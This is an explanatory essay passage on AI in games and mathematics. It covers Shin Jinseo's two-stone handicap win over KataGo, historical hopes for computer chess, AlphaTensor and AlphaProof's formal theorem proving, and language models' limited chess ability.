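In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo 2–1. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves out that Shin had a two-stone handicap. The Korean news report 이 (2026), in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, gives the conditions:

| | Shin | KataGo |
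|---|---|---|
| Handicap | Two stones on the board before White's first move | None |
| Time | Five hours, then 30 seconds a move | 20 seconds a move |

Shin had chosen the handicap. He said that beating a program in an even game was now impossible, that three stones would probably favour him, and that two were worth a try. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. It therefore had at most about 37 minutes to calculate in the 221-move final game.

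Two stones sound like very little on a board with 361 points, but a short calculation shows what they are worth:

1. Moving first is worth about 6 points under Korean rules, which is why White normally gets 6½ points in compensation.
2. Black is therefore about 6 points ahead on an empty board with the first move, and would be about 6 points behind if White had it. Gaining a turn is worth the difference, about 12 points.
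3. In an even game, Black has one stone on the board when White first moves. With a two-stone handicap Black has two, so Black has the usual 6 points and a free turn worth 12.
4. White gets almost no compensation in a handicap game, so Black starts about 18 points ahead.

羊城晚报 puts the advantage at about 17 points. In Hong Kong, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* says that Shin began the final game 18½ points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. Go programs calculate such percentages as if both sides will play about as well as the program. Shin couldn't play that well, and Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the handicap and extra time as an attempt to give the two sides roughly equal chances.

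Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, according to the Korean report *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). He won the second by 4½ points and the third by 11½. He had started both wins with a lead of 18½ points, so he gave back about 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third.

To protect his lead in the second game, Shin chose a long, well-known opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. This plan was unrelated to the ring attack. 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) reports that Shin afterwards credited playing his own Go instead of imitating AI, and said he would like to try again at a greater disadvantage.

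Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and KataGo could probably have done better with more time or special training. It generally looks for the best move against an opponent as strong as itself, even if another move would be more likely to confuse a person. In chess, volunteers have trained a version of Leela to play without one of its knights, and it has beaten grandmasters in fast games by setting problems people find hard.

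Computers' success at Go seemed sudden partly because a difference of one or two stones between strong players is enough to decide nearly every even game. A program that improves steadily can therefore go from losing almost always to winning almost always within a few years. In 2015 professionals were giving the best programs four stones, and the best programs are now around two stones stronger than professionals, a shift of about six stones in eleven years.

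The result also limits Moravec's argument. People may have no evolved skill at Go, but after years of training the best of them can come within about two stones of a program that has played many millions of games. KataGo isn't perfect, so the gap between these players and perfect play must be larger. Shin's generation has also learned from programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 and found that their decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared.

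### What researchers hoped chess would teach them

Shannon hoped that work on chess would help with translation and telephone routing. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw went further in 1958, writing that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, liked to call chess its Drosophila, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap and breeds quickly. He took the comparison from the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. By 1997 McCarthy was disappointed with computer chess. In *AI as Sport*, he wrote that if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for races, "we would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies," and he thought computer chess had developed in much the same way.

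People divide a position into parts, think about each and then consider how they interact. McCarthy wanted programs to do the same, and complained that chess programs instead made up for lacking this ability by calculating millions of times more than a person. He hoped Go would force programmers to give programs this ability, since the board is too large to treat as a whole. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without being programmed to divide positions this way, although its network may have learned to do something similar.

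Deep Blue supports McCarthy's complaint, because its chips were designed for chess and could not be used for other tasks such as translation. Researchers have applied AlphaZero's method more widely. In 2022 DeepMind used a version called AlphaTensor to look for ways of multiplying grids of numbers in fewer steps. It treated the search as a game for one player, and found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of zeros and ones, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with 47 multiplications instead of 49. Although the subject was new, the problem still suited the method because it had exact rules and a result that a computer could check.

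### Mathematics as a game without an opponent

Formal mathematics looks like a game of this kind. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician writes a statement and then a proof, and a computer checks every step. The position is the list of things still to prove, a move replaces one of them with something simpler, and the player wins when the list is empty.

| | Chess and Go | Formal mathematics |
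|---|---|---|
| Is a move legal? | The rules decide | The proof checker decides |
| Possible moves | Dozens or hundreds | No limit |
| Opponent | One, with opposed interests | None |
| End of play | Every game ends with a result | A search may never end |
| Value of a position | Computable in principle | No general method exists |

The number of moves has no limit because a step can introduce any number, formula or auxiliary theorem that might help. A network with one output for each move, like AlphaGo's, can't represent them all. The last row follows from a result that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936, that no procedure can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. Backward induction settles any chess position given enough time, but a program that hasn't found a proof after a year may be one step away from it, or there may be no proof to find.

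DeepMind's AlphaProof adapted AlphaZero's method to Lean, as Thomas Hubert and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The choice of next step is unlimited, so a language model proposes a few candidates. A tree search explores them, and training makes the model more likely to propose the steps found in successful proofs. Some steps split a problem into several cases, and the program has to prove them all, much as a chess player must have an answer to every reply.

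The lack of an opponent was a bigger difficulty. In self-play, a program always faces an opponent at its own level, but a theorem doesn't get harder as the prover improves. The researchers therefore had another model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions, which produced tens of millions of formal statements. Some were mistranslated but still usable, since a proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof. AlphaProof also generated many variations of the hardest problems and trained on those first.

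At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another program solved the geometry problem, and their combined score would have earned a silver medal. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its problems, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems in ordinary prose. People could read and mark the answers, so a proof checker was evidently not essential at that level. A checker matters more for proofs that nobody can read in full.

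Simon and Newell forecast in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. A computer arguably did so in 1996, when the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Moravec had rated theorem proving as about as hard for computers as chess, but programs took another 27 years after Deep Blue's victory to reach a silver-medal standard at a mathematics competition for school students. Exact rules and a reliable way to check proofs helped, but programs also had to generate useful ideas from an unlimited range, and work on chess had done little to prepare them for that.

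### Language models at the chessboard

General language models learn mainly from text, including records of chess games, and have played chess much worse than dedicated engines. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated in *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had a rating of about 1750, the level of a decent club player. It made an illegal move in about 16% of its games. GPT-4 played worse, although it was better at most other tasks.

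In August 2025 eight language models played in a chess tournament on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated o3's rating at about 1200 and Grok 4's at about 800. Another entrant, Kimi K2, lost its match because it kept choosing illegal moves. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 models led Kaggle's chess rankings, but those ratings compare language models only with each other. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may play much better.

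Language models' weak results at chess come from their method, since the game hasn't become any harder. A model given a list of moves has to work out where the pieces are before it can choose its own move. It may write a few thousand words of analysis in the time Stockfish takes to search billions of positions. One mistake about where a bishop is can make all of that analysis useless.

Ruoss's chess program plays well without search and is a transformer, like most language models, so the type of network doesn't explain why language models play chess poorly either. But the program learned only from Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions, while chess is a tiny part of a language model's training. A language model that can write and run code would do better to write an alpha-beta program and let it play than to choose the moves itself.
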